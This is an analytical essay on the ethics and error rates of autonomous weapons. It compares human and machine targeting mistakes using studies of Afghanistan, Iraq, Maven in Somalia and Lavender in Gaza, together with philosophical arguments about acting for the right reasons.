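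The table covers only mistakes about what an object is. In the last row, the operator and the machine may both identify a launcher correctly but still approve an attack that kills too many people in the clinic next door, or the missile may miss.

The figure of 2% also assumes that the machine and the operator make their errors independently. If the machine misses every protected object that the operator misses, the pair will attack 10% of protected objects, and the machine will have added no protection. This can happen when both rely on the same infrared picture, or on the same outdated record, as at Minab. Engineers call such cases common-mode failures. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

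The software's classification, the friend-or-foe signal and the operator's approval all failed when the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. If each had failed independently one time in ten, all three would have failed together one time in a thousand. But the identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises, and an army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". An operator who trusts the software this much repeats its mistakes, so the two checks don't fail independently.

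### Undue trust in the machine

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how easily a machine's advice can change a person's mind. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's advice was random, but it had told them it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

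When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people, online). Accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% when the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41.3% in the second. A humanlike appearance made little difference, since even a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box persuaded people 65.1% of the time.

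Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to model how armies identify targets. The participants weren't trained operators and had only a fleeting memory to rely on. The experiments show that people who are unsure can defer to a worthless adviser even when they believe lives are at stake, but they don't show how often officers would do so.

Undue trust affects the second row of the operator and machine table, in which only the operator recognises a protected object. If the operator defers to the machine in 58.3% of these cases, the pair will attack 2% + 0.583 × 18%, or about 12.5% of protected objects, compared with 10% for the operator alone. The pair does worse than the operator alone once the operator defers in more than 44% of these cases. If the operator always defers, the pair will attack 20%, the same as the machine alone.

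The experimental rate is probably too high for that row, because participants were less willing to change their answer when they had first identified civilians. But the calculation shows that adding a check can increase the number of wrongful attacks. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller's defence of autonomous weapons, credits him with a similar point, that a human "on the loop" is no panacea.

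Asking operators to decide before they see the machine's classification would not be enough, since Holbrook and colleagues' participants did that and then changed their minds. An army could instead make an operator's first judgment final whenever it is "protected". If the operator's and the machine's mistakes were independent, the pair would again attack only 2% of protected objects, but would also again spare 14.5% of lawful targets.

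Giving the operator and the machine partly different work also helps. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, automatically creates no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft, which it tracks more precisely than people can. Before it fires, an operator confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The operator can catch some mistakes that the software would repeat, provided he checks these things himself before pressing the button.

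## What has been measured about people and machines in the field

John Danaher made up the error rates in his example, in which a soldier goes wrong in 20% of attacks and a machine in 5%. Anyone who wants to measure the real rates first has to decide whose errors to count. Comparing only the soldier with the machine leaves out errors by the people who maintain the machine, decide where to send it and launch it.

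### Comparing people with people

Wood argues that the right comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using other weapons. His first example is a rifle that works well in a temperate forest but may jam often in a sandy desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out of it. It therefore means little to call a weapon reliable in general. Testers can only measure its reliability for a particular task when a particular person uses it.

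Wood applies this to anti-radiation missiles, which generally fly towards the strongest radio source they can find and can't tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a commander fired one into a city and it destroyed an airport's radar, Wood would blame the commander, because the missile did what anyone familiar with it would expect. The danger would not show up in a test of the missile on an empty range, but it would in a comparison of units with and without these missiles, because the comparison would also count the commander's mistake.

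The result also depends on what the army would have done without the autonomous weapon. Wood considers a drone that clears an enemy trench by itself, within a short period and a fixed area. He thinks the drone may be no worse than an artillery crew shelling the same trench, because the crew makes no further judgments about the people in it. A wounded soldier is in danger either way. If the alternative were infantry who could take him prisoner, the drone would look much worse.

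Wood's comparison is the right one for counting wrongful attacks, but hard to carry out. The two groups need to face similar enemies in similar places under similar orders, or the difference in wrongful attacks may have nothing to do with the weapons. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for autonomous weapons. Existing studies cover how people err with ordinary weapons, and a few reports cover people who choose targets with the help of software.

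### How people misidentify targets

The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA 2018) reviewed American operations in Afghanistan and Iraq to find out how well human judgment had protected civilians. It drew mostly on earlier studies of those wars, several done for the US military. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, meaning that troops attacked people they mistook for combatants.

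Collateral damage, in which a weapon hits a valid target and also harms civilians nearby, is the more familiar explanation for civilian deaths. CNA describes these civilians as unobserved, and failing to observe them is also an empirical error, so empirical errors may account for well over half of the casualties. CNA doesn't break down the other half, which may also include civilians whom commanders knew about and civilians harmed by weapons that went astray.

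Fear and expectation contributed to many of the misidentifications. In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province had been attacked every day for a week when they saw people moving rocks on a ridge, close to a spot from which the enemy had attacked them before. Nobody on the ridge wore a headscarf, so the soldiers assumed they were men, and one seemed to have a weapon on his back. The soldiers attacked, killing a girl and wounding four others, all aged between 6 and 17. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

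Watching a target for longer does not always help, because the information gained may not reach the people deciding whether to strike. In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a small group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. The occupants stopped to pray, and the vehicles drove away from the American troops they were supposedly about to attack. Analysts watching the same video told the crew that children were present, but the crew did not pass this on to the ground force making the decision. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties.

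People had approved all of these attacks, and CNA concludes that requiring a person to make the final decision to fire will not by itself protect civilians. It thinks commanders can do more to protect them before that point. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan studied normal daily life in an area so that its troops would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. It also placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and bombs. The force caused fewer civilian casualties, and its missions appeared no less successful. Several things changed at once, so it isn't clear how much each one helped.

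CNA's cases show that a person at the trigger is not enough, but the Uruzgan attack also shows that the person can help. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear. An autonomous weapon with no way to recognise this might have kept firing.

Soldiers also misidentify each other. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17%, came from friendly fire. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange objects on a convoy and wondered whether they were panels marking the vehicles as friendly. They asked their controller, who said no friendly forces were close. They decided the objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier and wounding four.

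In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a similar mistake he made as an officer. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of Rangers, an elite American infantry force, through a 27-hour battle in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

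Ramos writes that they engaged "the wrong location". The error could be empirical, if he approved fire on a place where he wrongly believed there were enemy fighters, or practical, if the gunners fired somewhere other than the place he had approved. His title suggests the first. All his sources agreed, but their reports may not have been independent, since men who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see enemies.

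He thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake. He still opposes letting machines make the decision in close ground combat, because that decision requires judging people's intentions. His own case supports the first view better than the second, because he seems to have lacked correct information rather than the ability to judge it.

None of this evidence gives a rate of error per attack. Misidentification could cause half of all civilian casualties whether troops misidentify people in one attack in ten or one in a thousand. CNA recommended that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit people by mistake, but eight years later, no state appears to have published such a comparison.

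### What American troops admitted in 2006

CNA was studying mistakes, so we can learn little from its figures about soldiers who knowingly harm civilians. For evidence on this, Ronald Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, relies on a 2006 survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, which gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq.

About 4% of the soldiers and 7% of the marines said they had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily, and roughly one in ten said they had damaged Iraqi property without need. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17% of each group thought troops should treat them all as insurgents. 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were more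 likely to admit mistreating people.

Arkin infers that a machine without anger or a wish for revenge could behave better. The survey gives him some support, because many troops held attitudes that could lead them to judge wrongly even when they had the facts right. But kicking a prisoner is not a targeting decision, and the published answers do not show how many respondents had wrongly shot someone. People may also hide what they have done, even in an anonymous survey.

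The survey also did not count how many opportunities each marine had to mistreat people. A marine who hit one person during months of daily patrols gave the same answer as one who hit someone every week. The benefit of replacing angry soldiers also depends on which soldiers the machines replace. An autonomous aircraft would replace a pilot, who rarely meets the people below and has little opportunity to physically abuse them. The survey has no data on how often pilots make moral errors.

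### Somalia before and after Maven

The evidence on software comes from decision-support systems, which leave the attack to people. This suits Wood's argument in one respect, because it allows a comparison between people with software and people without it. But the evidence can't show how an autonomous weapon would perform with nobody approving its targets.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, makes the most direct comparison so far. It appeared jointly with The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). According to Katrina Manson's book, the Pentagon brought Project Maven's image-recognition software to Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after that date. The first three rows below give the figures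 as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row follows from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

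The minimum death toll tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weaker. The rate rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this large roughly a quarter of the time.

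The Trump administration also changed the rules in 2017 by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", so commanders no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that approval for strikes moved from the White House to lower levels of command. These changes alone could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike. The Intercept (2025) reports that civilian casualties also rose in other American war zones, including Afghanistan and Yemen. That suggests the rules mattered, though Maven had also reached Iraq and Syria.

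The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes used Maven, so some of the 153 may have involved no AI. Bot Mutiny quotes The Intercept's own statement that establishing AI's role across enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a fair challenge to people who claim it did, but the data don't show that it increased harm either.

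Even the number of deaths is uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page covering the campaign since 2007, puts civilian deaths at 91 to 167, while US forces confirm five. That range includes only incidents that US forces confirmed or that Airwars rated "fair". A "fair" rating requires at least two credible sources and likely or confirmed military action nearby (The Intercept, 2020). Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 for four years, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 for the whole campaign. His count therefore probably includes incidents with weaker evidence, unless Airwars has since revised its records.

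The published article contains no response from the Pentagon. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny reports no figures from the company to support this.

Software can contribute to a wrongful attack without misidentifying anything, as it did in Syria in 2019. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm workers driving home. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm.

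The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and a person wrongly decided that it was hostile, so better recognition would not have saved the people killed. They might have survived if Maven had missed the vehicle.

### Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli software that ranks people in Gaza by inferred threat, is also a decision-support system. Yuval Abraham described its use in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

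The officers' accounts contain three separate problems, and the well-known 10% error rate covers only one. Staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The 10% is therefore the share of Lavender's selections that were wrong, not the share of all civilians it wrongly selected.

A 10% error rate among 37,000 people means about 3,700 misidentifications. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would put the true figure between about 2,400 and 5,000. More seriously, the sample describes only one setting of the software. Officers told Abraham that the army sometimes used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and that Lavender then marked police and civil defence workers. One also said that Lavender's training data had included civil defence workers. The check may even have counted some civilians as correct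 identifications, because Hamas also ran Gaza's civil government, and being affiliated with it does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

These misidentifications were empirical errors by the software. An officer who approved a wrong name made the same error and had little chance of noticing it in 20 seconds.

Commanders had also decided how many civilians they were prepared to kill. According to Abraham's sources, they accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and more than 100 in attacks on some senior militant commanders. *The New York Times* later reported an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. Identifying every target correctly would not have protected these civilians. If 15 deaths are excessive for one low-ranking fighter at home with his family, as they surely are in most cases, attacks that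 met the limit were moral errors by the people who set or applied it, since Lavender did not choose it.

Officers could exceed the limit without knowing it. For junior targets, they reportedly estimated how many people were in a building from the number who had lived there before the war and the share of the neighbourhood that had since left, without checking the building itself. If they estimated 12 people and 30 were sheltering inside, they also made an empirical error about the bystanders.

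A separate system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his home. Hours could pass before an aircraft bombed the home, and officers described killing families after the man had left. If an officer approved the strike because they wrongly believed the man was still there, the error was empirical. If the officer rightly decided to attack at once but the bomb came too late, the error was practical. An officer who knew that hours had passed, and could have checked but didn't bother, made a moral error about how much risk to impose on the family.

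An invented example shows how little the 10% rate measures. Suppose 100 strikes on homes each kill five relatives or neighbours. In ten of the strikes, the target was misidentified, and he dies too. In nine others, the target was correctly identified but has left the home.

| What happened | Strikes | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong man | 10 | 60 |
| Right man, but he had left | 9 | 45 |
| Right man, at home | 81 | 405 |

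Perfect identification and timing would prevent 105 of the 510 deaths. The other 405 would depend on what the commanders were willing to accept.

The Israeli military denies much of this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and weigh the expected civilian harm in each strike. *The Guardian* then reported a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described software that finds people who resemble known militants, which is hard to reconcile with the denial about AI. But Abraham's sources were anonymous, and no outsider has been able to examine the sample behind the 90% figure. The army also reportedly stopped checking whether strikes on junior militants had killed them, so it may not know how many of them had left.

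### Which errors these figures count

| What was counted | Kind of error | Whose error |
|---|---|---|
| About half of US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan came from misidentification (CNA) | Empirical | Troops, aircrews and the people who informed them |
| 19 of 109 US casualties in Iraq in 2003 came from friendly fire (CNA) | Mostly empirical | Troops and controllers, sometimes with a machine |
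| 4% of soldiers and 7% of marines admitted hitting or kicking a non-combatant without need (2006 survey) | Moral, but not in targeting | Individual troops |
| Two Rangers wounded in 2009 (Ramos) | Probably empirical, possibly practical | Ramos and his platoon |
| At least 25 civilian deaths in 64 strikes before Maven, and 79 in 153 after (Shabibi) | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| About 10% of the people Lavender marked | Empirical | The software and the officers who approved its choices |
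| 15 or 20 civilian deaths accepted for a junior militant in Gaza | Moral, where excessive | Commanders |
| Strikes in Gaza after the target had left, number unknown | Empirical, practical or moral | Officers and aircrews |

No public dataset appears to separate empirical, moral and practical errors. Most records of civilian harm describe who died but not why. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* (2022), an entry on a strike in Somalia, gives the type of strike, the number of dead and the strength of the evidence. Local sources disagreed about whether one of the dead was a militant or a civilian, so the entry lists "0–1" civilian deaths. Without knowing that person's status, nobody can tell whether there was an error or what kind it was.

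Armies have better access to the evidence, but they may not record what technology was used to select a target. Airwars asked US Central Command about a strike that had killed a man named Abdul-Rahman. A spokesperson said there was no indication that AI had played any part in choosing the target, but also that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of 85 strikes that one of its officials had described as using AI. Airwars has read hundreds of the US military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

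Without such data, nobody can fill in Danaher's example with real numbers, and claims that machines already make fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers are predictions. The evidence does suggest that the mix of errors varies widely between wars. In Afghanistan, a large share of the harm came from misidentification, which better sensors and software might reduce. In Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right, much of the harm was what commanders were willing to accept.

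Better records would allow a real comparison between soldiers and machines, though it could take many attacks. By the usual statistical standards, investigators would need about 75 attacks by each to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 5%. Telling a moral error rate of 2% from one of 3% would take about 3,800 attacks by each. The fighting would also have to be similar in both groups, which is difficult to arrange in a war.

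Autonomous weapons could make part of an investigation easier. A drone can store what it detected, the probability it assigned to each identification, and where it aimed, whereas investigators have to reconstruct a soldier's beliefs from memory and radio traffic. But the log won't include people the drone failed to detect, so someone still has to go to the site and find out who was there.

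## Whether fewer errors overall justify deployment

Suppose an army did keep such records, and they showed that in one kind of fighting a machine attacks wrongfully 5% of the time and soldiers 20% of the time. Many people would then think the army should use the machine.

1. An army that carries out an attack should use whichever available means it expects to cause the fewest wrongful attacks.
2. In some settings, an autonomous weapon will cause fewer wrongful attacks than any other available means.
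3. Therefore, in those settings, the army should use the autonomous weapon.

The second premise is a prediction that nobody has yet confirmed in the field. It is also harder to satisfy than it may seem, because the other available means include remotely piloted drones, software that only gives advice, and waiting until the target leaves the village. A machine may make fewer wrongful attacks than an infantry platoon but more than a patient drone crew.

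Philosophers argue mostly about the first premise. Under this premise, every wrongful attack counts equally, whatever kind of error caused it, and it doesn't matter who or what decides to kill.

### Arkin, Strawser and Heller

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* sums up his standard as performing better than the average soldier, not moral perfection. Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* lists Arkin's reasons for expecting machines to meet that standard, and they concern all three kinds of error. Machines will have better sensors and combine information from many sources faster. They can accept more danger to themselves to be surer of a target. They also lack fear and anger, which lead soldiers to behave unethically, and need not share people's cognitive biases.

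Arkin's standard is easier to meet than the one in the first premise. If the average soldier makes errors in 20% of attacks but a well-trained unit does so in only 4%, a machine with a 5% error rate does better than the average soldier. But by the fewest-errors argument, an army that could send the well-trained unit should still choose it over the machine.

Bradley Strawser, who later helped write the case against autonomous weapons, made a different argument in 2010 in defense of remotely piloted drones. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should, other things being equal, avoid exposing that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The chosen means must also not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. For example, an officer should not send a team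 of engineers to destroy a bridge if a drone can do it as well.

In a note to their 2015 article, Purves and colleagues observed that a similar argument would support a duty to deploy autonomous weapons, and said they found such arguments compelling. The 2022 post on the Blog of the APA builds one on Strawser's principle, concluding that states must deploy autonomous weapons that comply with the laws of war as well as systems with a person in the loop do.

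This version of the argument only requires the machine to make no more errors than people do, because the benefit is the safety of the army's own troops. The argument is therefore strongest when the machine replaces infantry, and weakest when it replaces a drone whose crew is already far from the fighting.

Kevin Jon Heller's 2023 defence of autonomous weapons relies on his prediction that machines will eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. In a 2025 reply, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic credit him with recognising soldiers' moral and cognitive flaws and with keeping attention on the people who use the weapons. But they treat the improvement he expects as only a possibility, and warn against reasoning from a fondness for technology. The warning is fair if it means that flawed soldiers should not be compared with finished, faultless machines, because people with the same flaws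 will label the training images, set the attack thresholds and choose where to send the weapons.

### Which people bear the remaining risk

Minimising the total number of wrongful attacks can be unfair to particular people. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, therefore defend autonomous weapons without relying on totals. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. Lenman compared two policies, and Simpson and Müller added two more.

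| Policy | Risk after the policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before so that others can be safer. Simpson and Müller reject it for that reason. Policy G also distributes risk unequally, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller would prefer H to G if both were possible, because H spreads the same total risk evenly.

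An autonomous weapon with a low error rate resembles policy G because it removes the attacking army's soldiers from danger altogether and lowers the risk to civilians on the other side. Nothing like policy H is available, because the safety soldiers gain when a machine replaces them can't be shared with those civilians.

A critic might object that civilians in a war never agreed to face the new danger of autonomous weapons, and that they gain nothing from it. Simpson and Müller reply that civilians do benefit if the weapons are less likely to kill them wrongly than soldiers would be. They compare this to a council building a dam upstream of a valley that often floods. The dam puts the villagers in a new danger because it might collapse, but they still benefit if they are less likely to drown in a collapse than they were in a natural flood.

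Simpson and Müller set two conditions for deployment. Civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. They reject increasing the danger to enemy civilians to protect an army's own soldiers. Their conditions are therefore stricter than those of an argument based only on soldiers' safety, which could favour a machine that posed the same risk to civilians as the soldiers it replaced.

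A machine with a lower average error rate than soldiers may still put townspeople in more danger than before, so the average can hide something like policy F. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, the army should in that case keep the machine out of towns, whatever its average error rate. The army would also fail their first condition if it used the machine's low error rate as a reason to attack so often that civilians were more likely to die.

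### The sociopathic soldier

Purves and colleagues accept that machines might one day make fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers. Their second objection is that a machine's attacks are morally objectionable even when its decisions are correct. This objection does not depend on whether anyone can codify moral judgment.

1. Whoever decides to kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons.
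3. Therefore, letting a machine decide whom to kill is morally objectionable, even if it decides correctly.

The first premise extends just war theory's requirement that states go to war with the right intention, for example to stop an invasion rather than to seize an oilfield. Augustine and Aquinas also cared about the individual soldier's state of mind. Purves and colleagues apply the requirement to each decision to kill during a war.

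Purves and colleagues support the second premise with two common accounts of acting for a reason. On the first, a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief lead them to act, as when someone destroys a launcher because they want to protect a town and believe the launcher threatens it. On the second, the person must treat some consideration, such as the threat to the town, as counting in favour of the act. Purves and colleagues think a machine can detect and attack a launcher, but that it has no desires or beliefs and does not treat anything as a reason.

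Their best-known example is a soldier who is a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the harm an act would cause someone as a reason not to do it. While his country is defending itself against an invasion, he joins the army, perhaps because he likes following orders, and kills many enemy soldiers. He attacks only combatants and never causes disproportionate harm, but his reasons for obeying these rules have nothing to do with morality. Dombrovszki, who criticises the example, quotes it at length and reports their inference that anyone who objects to sending this man to war should also object to sending an autonomous weapon.

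Real armies contain some sociopaths. Purves and colleagues reply that foreseeing that a few will get past recruiters is different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight. A state that fields autonomous weapons adopts such a policy. They make a similar point about a soldier who obeys the rules but fights out of racial hatred. An army might have one such soldier through bad luck, but if the state deliberately recruited racists, their motives would become part of its own conduct.

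Everyday examples suggest that motives can matter even when the outward act is the same. In one that Purves and colleagues borrow, a man who gives Mary flowers is being generous if he wants to cheer her up, but spiteful if he only wants to make her boyfriend jealous.

The sociopath is a less reliable example than the flowers because people have good reason to fear him. A man who keeps the rules only because he likes following orders might massacre prisoners if ordered to. The example stipulates that he never breaks the rules, but it is hard to ignore what such a person would normally do. Some of the discomfort may come from expecting future wrongful attacks, which a count of errors would already include. The objection works only if some discomfort remains when we are certain that he will never attack the wrong person. Many people would probably still feel some, but less.

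### How much the missing reasons weigh

Purves and colleagues describe their objection to autonomous weapons as *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against deployment but other considerations can outweigh it. They say this could happen if the weapons were significantly better than soldiers morally, for example because they made fewer moral or practical mistakes.

Purves and colleagues discuss a landmine that can distinguish soldiers from civilians. An ordinary landmine doesn't select its victims, since it explodes under whoever steps on it. The improved one would select them, and not for the right reasons, so it would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary one. But Purves and colleagues also accept that it would be morally better in one respect, because it would spare civilians, and that both facts must count in the final judgment.

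They do not say how many wrongful attacks a machine would have to prevent to outweigh its lack of moral reasons. In 100 attacks, a machine with a 5% error rate would make 15 fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers with a 20% rate, but it would make all 100 decisions without moral reasons. If soldiers always acted for the right reasons, they would be preferable only if each decision made without such reasons was more than 15% as bad as a wrongful attack. If soldiers acted for the right reasons only half the time, the threshold would be 30%.

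Those are high figures. Someone who preferred the soldiers in the first case would have to think that seven lawful attacks made without moral reasons were worse than one attack that wrongly killed a family. The two error rates come from John Danaher's example of the soldier and the machine, which makes the same point less formally. But if the machine's rate were 19% rather than 5%, a much smaller weight would be enough to favor the soldiers. The objection therefore matters most when machines and soldiers make about equally many errors.

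### Soldiers' bad reasons and commanders' good ones

The comparison also depends on why soldiers kill. One objection to autonomous weapons is that they can't act for the right reasons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom helped to devise this objection, concede in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that it "cuts both ways", because machines can't act for the wrong reasons either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines.

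Young (2022) argues in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that it is better to deploy a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons than ordinary troops who will probably act for the right ones. On his view, soldiers' reasons for acting are grounds for preferring them to such weapons only if the soldiers are ideal. Even that preference is open to challenge if the weapons would save lives.

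Avoiding bad reasons may not matter more than having good ones. Suppose nine soldiers in ten fight to protect their country and one fights out of hatred. Replacing all ten with machines would remove the nine good motives along with the bad one. Young's conclusion requires the hatred to count for much more than the nine good motives combined. That may be plausible if hatred leads to massacres, but then much of its weight comes from the massacres, which the error rate already includes.

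Dombrovszki looks for the right reasons in the commander. Armies give commanders much of the responsibility for what their soldiers do, so it may be enough for a commander to give the order with the right intention. This argument works well when the commander has a particular target in mind. An officer who sends a missile to destroy a launcher because it is shelling a town has acted for a good reason, whether or not the missile can act for reasons. The argument works less well when the officer chooses only an area, as in the test near Bakhmut. That officer had reasons for clearing the area, but could have had none for killing any particular person in it.

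Dombrovszki also argues that the resemblance to a sociopath is deliberate, because armies want machines that carry out orders without moral feelings. That explains why armies might want such weapons, but it does not answer the objection, since an army might want sociopaths for the same reason.

In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (*Res Publica*, 2024), James Simpson argues that the objection is unsound. He presents it as the claim that deploying autonomous weapons is impermissible even if they make moral decisions as well as people do. Purves and colleagues allow other considerations to outweigh the absence of the right reasons, so showing that this claim is false would not refute their whole position. A full refutation would have to show that this absence does not count against deployment at all.

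### Driverless cars

Purves and colleagues wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that would not also condemn driverless cars, but Dombrovszki argues that theirs does. A driverless car may have to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting three, and like an autonomous weapon, it cannot make that choice for moral reasons. If the lack of moral reasons makes the weapon objectionable, it should make the car objectionable too.

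Purves and colleagues answer that people build cars for peaceful purposes and weapons to kill, and that a car rarely makes life-and-death decisions, whereas a weapon does so routinely. They also do not mind much if the objection covers cars to some extent, because they think any machine should meet a high standard before it makes such decisions.

Dombrovszki replies that combatants are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of non-combatants should count when comparing how often the two machines make lethal decisions. He thinks the difference is small by that count. But Purves and colleagues object to how the weapon decides, which is the same whether or not the person it kills is a lawful target, so they have reason to count all its killings. Dombrovszki makes a stronger point when he asks how many lethal decisions are too many, a question they leave open.

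He also suspects that the difference in purpose explains why people dislike autonomous weapons. War has bad associations, but a state defending itself is allowed to use weapons, and better ones may protect civilians and bring peace sooner. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a weapon's purpose is bad in itself, but it is less effective against someone who thinks that killing on purpose, even when permissible, calls for more careful justification than causing an accident.

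The most useful answer from Purves and colleagues is that driverless cars would be worth having because they would make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people, not because they would be any better at moral judgment. A car that notices a cyclist sooner and brakes faster prevents deaths without settling any moral dilemma. In 2014 they could point out that Google's cars had driven over 700,000 miles on public roads without causing an accident, while human drivers would have averaged about 2.5 over that distance. The evidence was encouraging but thin, because a car exactly as accident-prone as a human driver would have had about an 8% chance of doing the same.

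This answer explains why driverless cars may be acceptable overall, but it does not sharply distinguish them from autonomous weapons, whose defenders also expect most of the benefit to come from fewer empirical and practical errors. The difference is how often the machine needs moral judgment. Driving is nearly all seeing what is there and steering around it, whereas every attack on a person involves a decision to kill. An autonomous weapon that only shoots down incoming rockets is much closer to driverless cars in this respect.

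### Respect and the permission to kill

Someone could reject the first premise of the fewest-errors argument by giving moral errors more weight than other errors. A civilian who dies because a camera failed has suffered a terrible accident, but there is also an insult in being killed by a weapon that correctly detected the civilian and rated the death as acceptable for destroying a lorry of blankets.

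Moral errors would need much more weight than other errors to change the result in Danaher's case. If moral errors are counted only where the facts were right, the machine in the earlier hypothetical breakdown makes about 30 moral errors and 20 others in 1,000 attacks, while the soldier makes about 18 and 180. The machine makes 12 more moral errors but 160 fewer of the others, so the soldier is the better choice only if a moral error is more than about 13 times as bad as another error. The victims and their families might not see why it should be, since the person is killed either way.

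Several philosophers object even to a machine's correct attacks. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* develops an idea from Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre", which holds that even enemies stand in a relationship with each other, so someone who attacks a soldier should be able to justify it to him by pointing to something about him, such as the threat he poses. Sparrow argues that this relationship is missing when a machine selects the target, because nobody has decided whether that person should live or die. He compares using autonomous weapons to treating the enemy as vermin. He admits that the theoretical basis for calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics claim, but thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

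A machine may not break the relationship. If an autonomous weapon is only a complicated tool, then the officer who launched it killed the target, and the relationship is between the two of them. If the weapon were a full moral agent, it could have such a relationship with the target itself. Sparrow's argument works only if the weapon is sophisticated enough to take the decision away from the officer but not enough to make it properly.

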